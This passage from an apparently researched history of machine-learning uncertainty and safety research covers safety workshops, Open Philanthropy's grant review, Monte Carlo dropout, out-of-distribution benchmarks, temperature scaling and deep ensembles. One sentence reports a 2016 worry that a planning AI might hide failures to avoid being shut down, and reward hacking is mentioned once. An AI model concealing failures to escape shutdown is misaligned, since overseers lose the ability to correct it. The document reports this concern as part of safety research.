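$$\mathbb{E}[f_1(x_1,a)\,f_2(x_2,b)\,f_3(x_3,c)] = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \pi_j\,(M_1)_{aj}(M_2)_{bj}(M_3)_{cj},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of class $j$ in the new data and $(M_v)_{ij}$ is the average score for class $i$ when the true class is $j$. Solving these equations gives the frequencies and average scores, and from them the model's expected loss. The amount of data required depends on the number of classes but not on the size of the inputs, and it grows without limit as the views become less informative about the label.

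Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits that they had altered to satisfy the assumption. They made each image from three random pictures of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They then changed the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts, and the estimated error stayed close to the true error. The experiment supports the mathematics but gives little evidence about whether natural images satisfy the assumption.

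Mistakes that the three classifiers share can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that 20% of the new images are dark, that all three classifiers are wrong on every dark image, and that nothing else has changed. The first classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. But because the classifiers always agree on dark images, their rates of agreement rise to 79.2%, 72.8% and 69.6%, and the formula now estimates the first classifier's accuracy at 91%, slightly higher than before.

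Steinhardt and Liang called the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They showed how to relax it when the views depend on each other through known subclasses, such as different ways of writing the digit 4, and left other cases of partly dependent views open. Liang and colleagues treated finding weaker assumptions as the main problem for both methods.

### Shared meetings in 2016 and 2017

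MIRI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute held a colloquium in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI* lists a week each on transparency, robustness, specifying preferences and interactions between agents. Transparency came first because the organisers considered it part of many approaches to robustness. Several FLI grant winners spoke, including Ermon, and one technical talk covered variational inference, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian posterior. One worry raised during the robustness week, which better calibration would not address, was that a system that can plan may have a reason to hide failures that would get it shut down.

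Dietterich's colleague Alan Fern gave a talk called "Toward Recognizing and Explaining Uncertainty". Dietterich's *Issues Concerning AI Transparency* (2016) connected uncertainty with transparency more explicitly. He wrote that people working with an AI system need to understand what it knows and does not know, and when they can trust it. He thought one sign of a good explanation was that users could predict when the system would ask for help.

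Dietterich also wanted explanations to be faithful to the system's mechanism, and suggested changing a component and observing the consequences. Mechanistic interpretability researchers later relied heavily on such interventions. But Dietterich doubted that people who demanded explanations would use them. In the 1980s, buyers of expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) insisted on an explanation facility, but he said nobody used it.

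The next meeting was a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", held in New York on 23 June at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016) invited papers on robustness, adaptation to change, and monitoring, which meant giving people ways to judge whether a system still works. Steinhardt organised the workshop with Dietterich, Liang, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) helped organise and pay for it, according to its annual report for 2016, *Making a Difference*.

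Researchers interested in explanation had a competing workshop in New York on the same day. Kim, Malioutov and Varshney (2016) collected its papers in *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*. Varshney had earlier put epistemic uncertainty into his definition of safety.

The two subjects clashed again in December at NIPS (now NeurIPS), another leading conference, where the first Bayesian Deep Learning workshop met a day later. The workshop book for NIPS (2016) lists the organisers:

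| Workshop | Date | Organisers | Known safety sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild | 9 December | Hadfield-Menell, Weller, Duvenaud, Steinhardt, Liang | CSER |
| Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems | 9 December | Wilson, Kim, Herlands | FLI |
| Bayesian Deep Learning | 10 December | Gal, Louizos, Ghahramani, Murphy, Welling | None |

The workshops had no organisers in common, but some people spoke at more than one. Ian Goodfellow discussed adversarial examples at the reliability workshop and adversarial robustness at the Bayesian one. Finale Doshi-Velez spoke about evaluating interpretability on the first day and about Bayesian neural networks on the second.

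The NeurIPS workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* was the most explicit about safety. It added "awareness" to the earlier themes, meaning the ability to detect that conditions have changed or that a model may be miscalibrated. CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, co-sponsored the workshop to make safety part of the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. The workshop featured 29 papers.

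FLI also counted the interpretability workshop as an AI safety event, but the organisers' description in NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems* never mentions safety. It emphasises scientific insight and gives the example of a crime-prediction model that might help officials design better policies. Some talks were still relevant to safety. For example, Rich Caruana described a readable model of pneumonia risk that exposed surprising patterns in the data, so that doctors could recognise and remove them. Such patterns had previously prevented more complex models from being used.

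The Bayesian workshop's description doesn't mention safety either. It begins with the complaint that most deep learning models "cannot represent their uncertainty", then covers the history of Bayesian neural networks and the new techniques that had revived them. The workshop book lists no sponsor, and FLI did not list the workshop among those it sponsored that year. So there is no sign that safety funders paid for it, although its subject was close to what the reliability workshop called awareness.

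The workshop *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* returned to ICML in 2017. Its listed concerns again included distributional shift and miscalibration, and one of its questions was how human factors affect the monitoring of AI systems.

### Open Philanthropy's review of the programme

In April 2017, a year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy reviewed what its grant had achieved. Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the programme and by then managed Open Philanthropy's AI grants, considered four projects particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cut-off before Open Philanthropy's money arrived, and six of those had gone fairly well.

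The review also reported wider benefits. Open Philanthropy thought Steinhardt's ICML workshop was good for building the field. Stuart Russell had persuaded the US National Science Foundation to include language similar to FLI's in a call for research on systems that monitor themselves. Open Philanthropy also thought the publicity around the grants might be connected with an explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence of this.

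Despite these benefits, Open Philanthropy had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that were nominally about safety but in practice continued work the researchers would have done anyway. It did not name specific projects.

FLI's list of publications gives some support to the worry. Its "AI Safety Publications" for 2016 include papers on differentially private bandit algorithms and on hash functions for probabilistic inference, whose links to safety are indirect. The headline figures of 43 papers and 87 workshops don't resolve the question, because they measure only activity, and the workshop count includes events that grant winners took part in but did not run. The reviewers were also not fully independent. Dewey had helped to run the programme he was assessing, Steinhardt was one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, and FLI's staff read the review before publication.

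But continuing earlier work isn't always a failure. Liang had worked on GeoQuery for years before his grant, and in the work on unanimous prediction, researchers kept that task and asked a safety question about it. Khani and colleagues could find only one earlier study of such systems that focused on precision, and it used hand-written rules.

The grants were also small. Many projects had about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. That was enough for a laboratory to add a safety question to its existing research, but hardly enough to reorganise around one.

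## Bayesian deep learning as a safety method, 2015 to 2019

None of the Future of Life Institute's project summaries mentioned Bayesian neural networks, but researchers in that field soon began to present their work as a contribution to safety. Yarin Gal, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, made one of the fullest cases for this view in his thesis. His method builds on a theory from around 1990 that had long required too much computation to use on large networks.

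### From prior to prediction

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior $p(\theta)$ over its weights, usually a bell curve centred on zero for each one. Given training inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$, Bayes' theorem turns the prior into the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) = \frac{p(Y \mid X, \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(Y \mid X)}, \qquad p(Y \mid X) = \int p(Y \mid X, \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The numerator is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights. A researcher runs the network, computes the probability it gives the training outputs, and multiplies by the prior. The denominator is the integral of this product over all possible settings. Linear regression has an exact formula for it, but a neural network's outputs depend on its weights through many nonlinear layers, and no formula is known. A grid search is also infeasible, since even ten values for each of 100 weights would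 take $10^{100}$ runs. A prediction then needs a second integral over all the weights, to average the network's outputs over the posterior.

Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$ and adjusts $q$ until it is as close to the posterior as possible. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Measuring it directly would require the unknown posterior, but an identity avoids the problem:

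$$\log p(Y \mid X) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(Y \mid X, \theta)] - \text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \text{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid X, Y)\bigr).$$

The left-hand side does not depend on $q$, so raising the lower bound reduces the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The bound's first term rewards fitting the data, and its second penalises moving away from the prior. Researchers can estimate both terms by sampling weights from $q$, so they can replace an intractable integral with an optimisation problem that deep learning software handles well.

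The KL divergence heavily penalises the approximation $q$ for covering weights that the posterior rules out, but only lightly for missing weights that the posterior allows. The approximation therefore tends to be too narrow and to understate uncertainty, which is a problem for safety. Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, acknowledged the understatement but thought it did not seem to matter much in practice.

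The thesis also explains why earlier versions had not caught on. In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used an equivalent method on a small network. Their version treated every weight as independent and could work quite badly. In 1998 David Barber and Christopher Bishop did better by tracking how weights vary together, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of weights, so a network with a million weights has about 500 billion pairs. In 2011 Alex Graves scaled the independent version to large networks and datasets, but its results were still poor.

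### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and his supervisor, Zoubin Ghahramani, proposed a way to measure a network's uncertainty using dropout, which most practitioners already used in training. Dropout sets each unit in a layer to zero with probability $p$ on every training pass, which stops the network from fitting its training data too closely. Developers normally switch it off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on, run the same input through the network several times with a new random choice of units each time, and average the outputs. The spread of the outputs measures the network's uncertainty. In a 2017 talk, *Bayesian Deep Learning*, Gal wrote the procedure in five lines of code, with ten passes.

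When the output is a number, the estimated variance is

$$\text{Var}[y] \approx \tau^{-1} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(\hat{y}_t - \bar{y}\bigr)^2,$$

where $\tau^{-1}$ is the variance of the noise in the data, $\hat{y}_t$ is the output of pass $t$ and $\bar{y}$ is the average output. Suppose four passes put an obstacle 18, 20, 20 and 22 metres away, and the noise variance is 1. The prediction is 20 metres with a variance of $1 + 2 = 3$, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 metres.

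The link to Bayesian inference comes from a piece of algebra. Let $h$ be the outputs of one layer, $M$ the weight matrix that multiplies them, and $\epsilon$ a list of random zeros and ones. Then

$$(h \odot \epsilon)\,M = h\,\bigl(\text{diag}(\epsilon)\,M\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting the matching row of the weight matrix to zero. Each pass therefore uses a network drawn at random from a distribution $q$, in which every row is either zero or at its trained value.

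Gal showed that ordinary dropout training also fits this $q$ by variational inference. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, called weight decay, with some strength $\lambda$. With a bell-curve prior and enough hidden units, training with dropout and weight decay follows approximately the same gradients as maximising the lower bound, provided that

$$\lambda = \frac{l^2(1-p)}{2N\tau},$$

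where $N$ is the number of training examples and $1/l$ is the standard deviation of the prior. Anyone who had trained a network with dropout had therefore also fitted an approximate posterior, whether or not they meant to. Gal wrote that existing models could supply uncertainty "for free—without changing a thing".

The theorem identifies what dropout approximates, but not how closely. A distribution that allows each row only two values is a rough substitute for a posterior, and Gal called it crude. He also warned that the resulting uncertainty is not calibrated. A standard deviation of 5 would be high for a model that gives most validation examples values between 0.2 and 2, but low for one that gives them values between 10 and 15. He suggested ranking each new input's uncertainty against the validation set. An operator can use this ranking to find unusual inputs, but not to estimate how often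 the model will be wrong.

### Separating disagreement from noise

For a classifier, each dropout pass gives a set of class probabilities, and the entropy formula given earlier splits their uncertainty into two parts. Suppose two passes give a photograph probabilities of $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$ for cat and dog. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each pass on its own has an entropy of

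$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits},$$

so about 0.47 bits are aleatoric and the other 0.53 come from disagreement, which makes them epistemic.

One use for the split is active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label next. A photograph on which plausible networks disagree should teach the model more than one that is simply blurred. Gal's talk reports how many labelled images were needed to bring the error rate on handwritten digits down to 5%. The number was 835 when images were chosen at random, 335 when chosen by disagreement between networks, 355 by total entropy, and 295 by the share of passes that differed from the most common answer. Uncertainty helped a great deal, but isolating the epistemic part added little, perhaps because few of the digits are ambiguous. The split should matter more when some inputs are much noisier than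 others. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) used the split to find informative examples in that setting.

A network can also learn how noisy each input is. Gal's thesis describes a network that outputs a precision $\tau$ along with its prediction $f(x)$, and trains on the loss

$$\frac{\tau}{2}\bigl(y - f(x)\bigr)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log \tau.$$

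Lowering $\tau$ reduces the penalty for a mistake but increases the second term. If the typical error on images with glare is 2 metres, the loss is lowest when the predicted variance $1/\tau$ is 4, so nobody has to label the images as noisy. In 2017, Gal and Alex Kendall, another Cambridge student, combined this kind of learned noise with Monte Carlo dropout for computer vision. Kendall presented the work as a safety method, under the title *Bayesian Deep Learning for Safe AI*.

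Engineers can reduce a car vision system's epistemic uncertainty about an unusual vehicle by training it on more pictures of such vehicles, but they need a better camera or a second sensor to reduce aleatoric uncertainty from glare.

### The argument from safety

Gal had first promoted his work for reasons other than safety. The abstract of *Modern Deep Learning through Bayesian Eyes*, a talk from the third year of his doctorate, offers deep learning a firmer mathematical basis and does not mention safety. By September 2016 his thesis had a section on AI safety, and his post announcing the thesis listed that discussion first among the new material.

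In that section Gal distinguished his idea of AI safety from one that he said mostly concerned reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. As an example of the latter he cited the discussion of reward hacking in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues. His own concern was supervised models whose wrong outputs could endanger people. But the two programmes were closer than his description implied, because Amodei and colleagues had also discussed such models under distributional shift, with the example of a medical classifier that is confidently wrong.

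His examples included a cancer detector whose guess about a scan unlike any in its training data biases a doctor, and a trading program that issues an unusual order. He wrote that developers could send uncertain outputs to a person or to a slower, more elaborate model. He also suggested that a warning that the vision system was uncertain could have prompted the driver to take over before the fatal Tesla crash of 2016, though an inattentive driver might have missed it.

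In September 2017, a user of LessWrong, a forum where people interested in AI risk often met, posted about the thesis after getting a link to it at work. The post scored three points, and its only comment pointed out that the link was missing. One post is weak evidence, but it suggests the thesis met with little enthusiasm there.

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017), from a group at Cambridge, made the most developed argument. Its title echoed that of the 2016 agenda, but it cited the agenda only for the point that metrics are hard to specify without unintended consequences. Adrian Weller, a co-author, had helped organise the "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" workshops.

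They started from the way driving software is built. A perception component identifies objects, a prediction component estimates where those objects will go, and a decision component steers and brakes. If perception passes on only its best guess, the later components cannot know that it was nearly a toss-up. McAllister and colleagues wanted each component to pass on probabilities instead. If $s$ stands for the possible states of the road, the prediction component would compute

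$$p(\text{turn} \mid \text{image}) = \sum_s p(\text{turn} \mid s)\,p(s \mid \text{image}).$$

In their example, a self-driving car approaches a junction and fails to detect that an oncoming car is signalling a turn across its path. Suppose the perception system gives a 30% chance that the indicator is flashing, drivers turn 90% of the time when they signal and 0.1% of the time when they don't, and the car should slow down whenever the chance of a turn is above 1%. If the perception system reports only "not flashing", the estimated chance of a turn is 0.1% and the car drives on. If it passes on the probabilities, the estimated chance is $0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.001 \approx 27\%$, and the car slows down, avoiding a crash despite the same perception error.

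This is a good argument for passing on uncertainty, but a weaker one for Bayesian methods in particular. McAllister and colleagues objected that an ensemble's uncertainties cannot necessarily be combined in a meaningful way, but its average prediction is also a probability and would fit into the same sum. The argument depends most on the 30% being roughly right, and Gal had already warned that Monte Carlo dropout did not guarantee this.

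The junction was also hypothetical, and the paper reported no driving tests. It listed several unsolved problems. As far as its authors knew, nobody had studied how a prediction component should handle uncertain inputs about the scene. Passing on many samples might be too slow for a moving car, and errors from several approximations could accumulate along the chain.

Interpretability was a second theme of the same 2017 paper. McAllister and colleagues wanted a car to answer questions such as "why did you turn left?" and to show its intermediate estimates of depth and motion so that engineers could find faults. They also suggested studying which changes to an image make a system more or less uncertain. Their safety proposals thus covered both uncertainty and explanation, but the explanations were for passengers, engineers and insurers, and did not require anyone to reverse engineer the network.

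Researchers continued to use driving to argue for Bayesian deep learning. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2019) noted that self-driving cars had covered millions of miles but still offered few safety guarantees, and called Bayesian neural networks particularly appealing for that reason.

### A test in collision avoidance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) tested whether uncertainty estimates could make an agent behave more safely. The three researchers worked at MIT on vehicles that move among pedestrians. In their simulation, a vehicle had to reach a goal while avoiding one moving obstacle, and it chose among 11 manoeuvres at each step. Five networks, trained on different samples of the vehicle's experience, predicted the probability that each manoeuvre would end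 in a collision. Each network made 20 dropout passes, which gave 100 predictions per manoeuvre in an average of 32 milliseconds.

The vehicle then took the manoeuvre $u$ with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}(u) = 200\,\text{Var}(P_{\text{coll}}) + 25\,\mathbb{E}(P_{\text{coll}}) + 2\,t_{\text{goal}},$$

where $P_{\text{coll}}$ is the predicted collision probability and $t_{\text{goal}}$ the estimated time to the goal. Suppose a direct route and a detour both have an average collision probability of 10%, with variances of 0.05 and 0.005 and times of 3 and 5. The direct route costs $10 + 2.5 + 6 = 18.5$ and the detour $1 + 2.5 + 10 = 13.5$, so the vehicle takes the detour. Without the variance term the costs would be 8.5 and 12.5, and it would go straight ahead.

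A vehicle that always avoids uncertainty may never learn to get around an obstacle. Lütjens and colleagues therefore began training with a large negative weight on variance, which rewarded exploration, and raised it steadily to 200. In a difficult case with a fixed obstacle, a vehicle trained with a constant penalty on variance got stuck with a policy that crashed in 80% of runs.

In the main test, they disturbed the vehicle's observations in four ways that did not occur in training. The baseline was the same system with the weight on variance set to zero.

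| Condition | Total variance over the 11 manoeuvres | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.363 | Similar |
| Noise added to position and velocity | 0.820 | Fewer |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | Similar |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

A probability can have a variance of at most 0.25, so the total cannot exceed 2.75. With the obstacle's position hidden, the predictions disagreed almost as much as they could. The measure clearly detected all four disturbances, and the vehicle had fewer collisions in three of them. But Lütjens and colleagues plotted the collisions without stating the counts, so it is hard to judge how much safer the vehicle became.

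In a further test, Lütjens and colleagues trained the vehicle among obstacles that cooperated to avoid collisions, then tested it among obstacles that did not. Its uncertainty should have risen but barely did. This was close to the danger that had motivated the work, a pedestrian who behaves unlike those in training. They suggested that the uncooperative obstacles may have resembled the training data, since both kinds of obstacle move in straight lines when far away, or that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty. If the first explanation is right, a better estimate of unfamiliarity might not help, because the observations were familiar and only the right response had changed.

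### Whether dropout gives a posterior

Other researchers had already questioned whether dropout measures uncertainty as a posterior should. A posterior should narrow as data accumulate, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) gave a short proof in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the spread of dropout's predictions need not. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias and sees one head and one tail has a posterior with a standard deviation of about 0.22. After 100 heads and 100 tails, the standard deviation is about 0.035. Dropout training minimises an average loss over the data, and copying every example 100 times leaves that average unchanged. The trained weights and the random masks therefore stay the same, and so does the spread of the predictions.

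Osband and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, admitted that the example was somewhat contrived. Their example also keeps the weight decay fixed, whereas Gal's formula makes $\lambda$ smaller as $N$ grows. But correcting that would not change the dropout rate. If training switches off a unit half the time, it will do so however much data there is. Gal had pointed out that later layers can transform this noise, so the variance of the predictions need not match the variance of the weights. The predictions can therefore have a sensible variance, but this is not guaranteed.

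The main reply was to learn the dropout rate from the data. Gal's thesis did this by adding a term to the loss for each layer,

$$-\frac{K}{N}H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $K$ is the number of inputs to the layer. This term favours a rate of 0.5, but its influence fades as $N$ grows, and the rate can then fall. Gal tested the idea on noisy points along a straight line. With 10 points, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer except the first. With 10,000 points they had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.2, the first layer's rate was close to zero, and the epistemic uncertainty had shrunk too. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, developed this into a practical method. They noted that searching for a good rate by trial and error was too expensive for large models and impossible in reinforcement learning, where the amount of data keeps changing.

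Osband and colleagues accepted that learning the dropout rate improves the approximation, but replied that it does not guarantee how close the result is to exact Bayesian inference. Learning the rate does answer the specific complaint about copied data. Relying on it also means accepting that a network trained with a fixed dropout rate does not supply a trustworthy posterior without extra work, and much of the method's appeal had been that it seemed to.

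Osband and colleagues proposed an alternative: an ensemble in which each network has a different fixed random function added to its output. Training makes the networks agree where there are data, while the random functions help keep their predictions different elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise and priors, this gives exact samples from the posterior. For deep networks, they had experiments but no such proof.

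### Where the researchers worked and who paid

The Bayesian Deep Learning workshop, first held in December 2016, gave the field a regular meeting at one of the main machine learning conferences. Gal, who by 2018 led a research group at Oxford, was an invited speaker at that year's workshop (NeurIPS, 2018). Researchers in the field published at the same general conferences as other machine learning researchers. Gal and Ghahramani published Monte Carlo dropout at ICML, Osband and colleagues published their reply at NeurIPS, and the paper on autonomous vehicles appeared at IJCAI, a long-established AI conference.

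Most of the money also came from outside the safety community. Google paid for three years of Gal's doctorate, and the chip company Qualcomm paid for the fourth. Ford supported the collision experiments at MIT. In the paper on autonomous vehicles, Weller acknowledged support from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, under a government research council grant. He also thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a charity that supported him through a Cambridge centre on the future of AI. Of these funders, the trust had the closest connection to AI safety.

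According to Gal's profile for the 2018 workshop, people were using his group's tools in medicine, robotics and astronomy, and he advised a medical imaging company and a robotics company. Hospitals and car makers with no view on the risks of advanced AI could still want models that indicate when their predictions are uncertain. Researchers in Bayesian deep learning could therefore keep safety as one reason for their work without depending on safety funders.

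## How benchmarks came to set the direction of uncertainty research, 2017 to 2022

A hospital that wants a model to flag doubtful diagnoses needs the flags to be reliable, whether or not they come from a posterior. From late 2016, researchers built shared tests for any method, Bayesian or not. The first methods tested were very simple and proved hard to beat.

### The softmax baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked how much a developer can learn from the confidence that a classifier already produces. Their score is the largest softmax probability,

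$$s(x) = \max_k p(y = k \mid x).$$

A developer flags an input as likely misclassified, or as out-of-distribution (OOD), when the score falls below a threshold. This requires no retraining and almost no extra computation.

The confidence itself was misleading, since a network trained on handwritten digits classified random noise with an average confidence of 91%. But it was usually even more confident about real digits, so sorting inputs by confidence still separated the two fairly well. The AUROC, for which 50% is no better than guessing, was 90%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the AUROC against photographs of scenes was 95%. Results were worse when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. For a program trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC against weblogs was only 61%.

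A detector with a high AUROC can also raise many false alarms when mistakes are rare. The digit classifier was wrong on 1.7% of its test images, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 97%. But the average precision was 48%, which roughly means that only half of the flagged images were real mistakes.

Hendrycks and Gimpel gave safety as a motive, writing that estimating when a model is wrong is of great concern to AI safety and citing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on classifiers that fail silently. Much of their influence came from their tests. They paired existing datasets, one familiar to the classifier and one not, chose the measures, and invited others to improve on their results. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), they coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and their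 baseline was still not easy to beat five years later.

### Temperature scaling

In 2005, researchers found that neural networks were usually well calibrated on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues found that the larger and more accurate networks of 2017 were not. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photograph, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a small network of an older design. They offered a plausible explanation, though they did not claim to have proved it. Once a network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. During one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's predicted probabilities got worse.

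Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j/T}}.$$

Developers choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. For example, with two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the model's confidence is 98%. A temperature of 2 reduces the logits to 2 and 0 and the confidence to 88%. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

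Temperature scaling cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible version, which fitted a matrix, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it had too many parameters for the small held-out set.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. Amodei and colleagues had warned that this rarely holds in practice. Guo and colleagues gave self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as reasons for wanting better confidence estimates, and did not cite the 2016 agenda.

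### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed an equally plain alternative to Bayesian networks. A developer trains $M$ networks, each from a different random start and with the data in a different order, and averages their predictions:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m).$$

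The three DeepMind researchers recommended $M = 5$. They also trained on images slightly altered to fool the network, but this helped only on some datasets and they made it optional.

Amodei and colleagues had been interested in the bootstrap, which trains each network on a different resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried it and got worse results. A resample of $N$ examples contains each original example with probability $1 - (1 - 1/N)^N \approx 63\%$, so each network misses more than a third of the data. Random starts made the networks different enough without resampling.

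On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a single network had an error rate of 22.2%, an ensemble of five had 19.1% and an ensemble of ten had 18.7%. The log loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, fell from 0.96 to 0.81 and then 0.79. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. In another test, the researchers trained networks on digits and then showed them letters. Monte Carlo dropout classified some letters as digits with near certainty, while the ensemble did so much less often.

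Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian and thought its success might surprise the Bayesian deep learning community. They cited the 2016 agenda on the harm that confident mistakes can do, and offered their tests as a benchmark for others. Their accuracy figures, like those of Guo and colleagues, mattered because every later method had to beat them, but are now only of historical interest.

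### The 2019 comparison under shift

These early tests mostly used familiar data or completely unfamiliar data. Snoek and Nado, with Yaniv Ovadia and six other researchers at Google and DeepMind, compared how methods performed as the data shifted gradually away from the training set. They cited Amodei and colleagues on why such shifts matter for safe deployment. Lakshminarayanan, one of the inventors of deep ensembles, was on the team that evaluated them, but the team released its code and all the models' predictions for others to check.

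"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" compared a plain network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, ensembles of ten networks, and two versions of dropout and variational inference that needed less computation because they applied the method only to the last layer. The tests used rotated and shifted digits, and photographs that had been blurred or had noise added. For a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, a growing share of the input categories was replaced with random ones. Other tests used inputs that belonged to none of the classes a network had learned, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

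Since a useless forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, the team also used proper scoring rules, on which a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probabilities. One of these, the Brier score, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome for a yes-or-no event. The forecaster who gives a calibrated but unhelpful 30% chance of rain every day has an average Brier score of

$$0.3 \times (1 - 0.3)^2 + 0.7 \times (0 - 0.3)^2 = 0.21,$$

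while one who always knows the outcome scores 0.

The table gives the ECE that each method exceeded on a quarter of the shifted test sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisement clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 28.8% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| Temperature scaling | 18.0% | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 17.4% | 10.9% | 11.6% |
| Dropout, last layer only | 29.2% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
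| Variational inference | 18.7% | Not reported | 25.4% |
| Variational inference, last layer only | 27.5% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 11.0% | 5.3% | 14.1% |

Every method got worse as the shift increased, and good calibration on familiar data did not predict good calibration under shift. Temperature scaling, which had been fitted to familiar data, did worse than no correction on the advertising task. Ensembles did best overall. On the advertising task, their Brier score was the best at most levels of shift, but their ECE was in the middle of the group.

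The team tested whether ensembles were better only because they had more parameters. Networks with twice as many filters (the units that detect patterns in an image) were no better calibrated under moderate or severe shift, so size alone did not seem to explain the result.

The ranking was quite different on handwritten digits, where variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary test images but easily the best Brier score under severe shift. The team could not get it to work well on larger problems, so researchers who had tested only on digits, a common choice because it takes little compute, would have recommended the wrong method.

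Even the best method, the ensemble, was far from reliable. In one test, the team trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from genetic sequences, then tested them with sequences from 60 other classes mixed in. The ensemble was right on less than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, who had co-organised the interpretability workshop at NIPS in 2016, argued in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019) that these results were good news for Bayesian methods. In his view, a method is Bayesian if it averages over plausible weights instead of relying on one setting, as a deep ensemble roughly does.

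Wilson explained the ensembles' success in terms of the integral that defines a Bayesian prediction. Estimating it with only a few networks requires networks that fit the data well but make different predictions, since adding a nearly identical network provides almost no new information. Variational inference usually explores the neighbourhood of a single solution. Ensembles train each network from scratch and reach several separate solutions, so they may estimate the integral better than methods with a more explicitly Bayesian derivation. Wilson added that ensembles also use much more computation, and that single-solution methods might perform better if given the same amount.

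Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had distinguished Bayesian averaging from combining models. Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and that the data have not yet identified it. Some ensembles instead combine models to represent something that no single member could, which can help when none of the members is correct. Wilson accepted the distinction but argued that deep ensembles belong with Bayesian averaging, because their members would all converge on the same solution if the data clearly favoured one.

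Although the label doesn't change a benchmark score, it affects what researchers should try next. If ensembles do well because they are close to the true posterior, a closer approximation should do even better.

### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, cast doubt on that expectation. The group, which included Snoek, studied what happens when one sharpens the posterior with a temperature:

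$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\bigr)^{1/T}.$$

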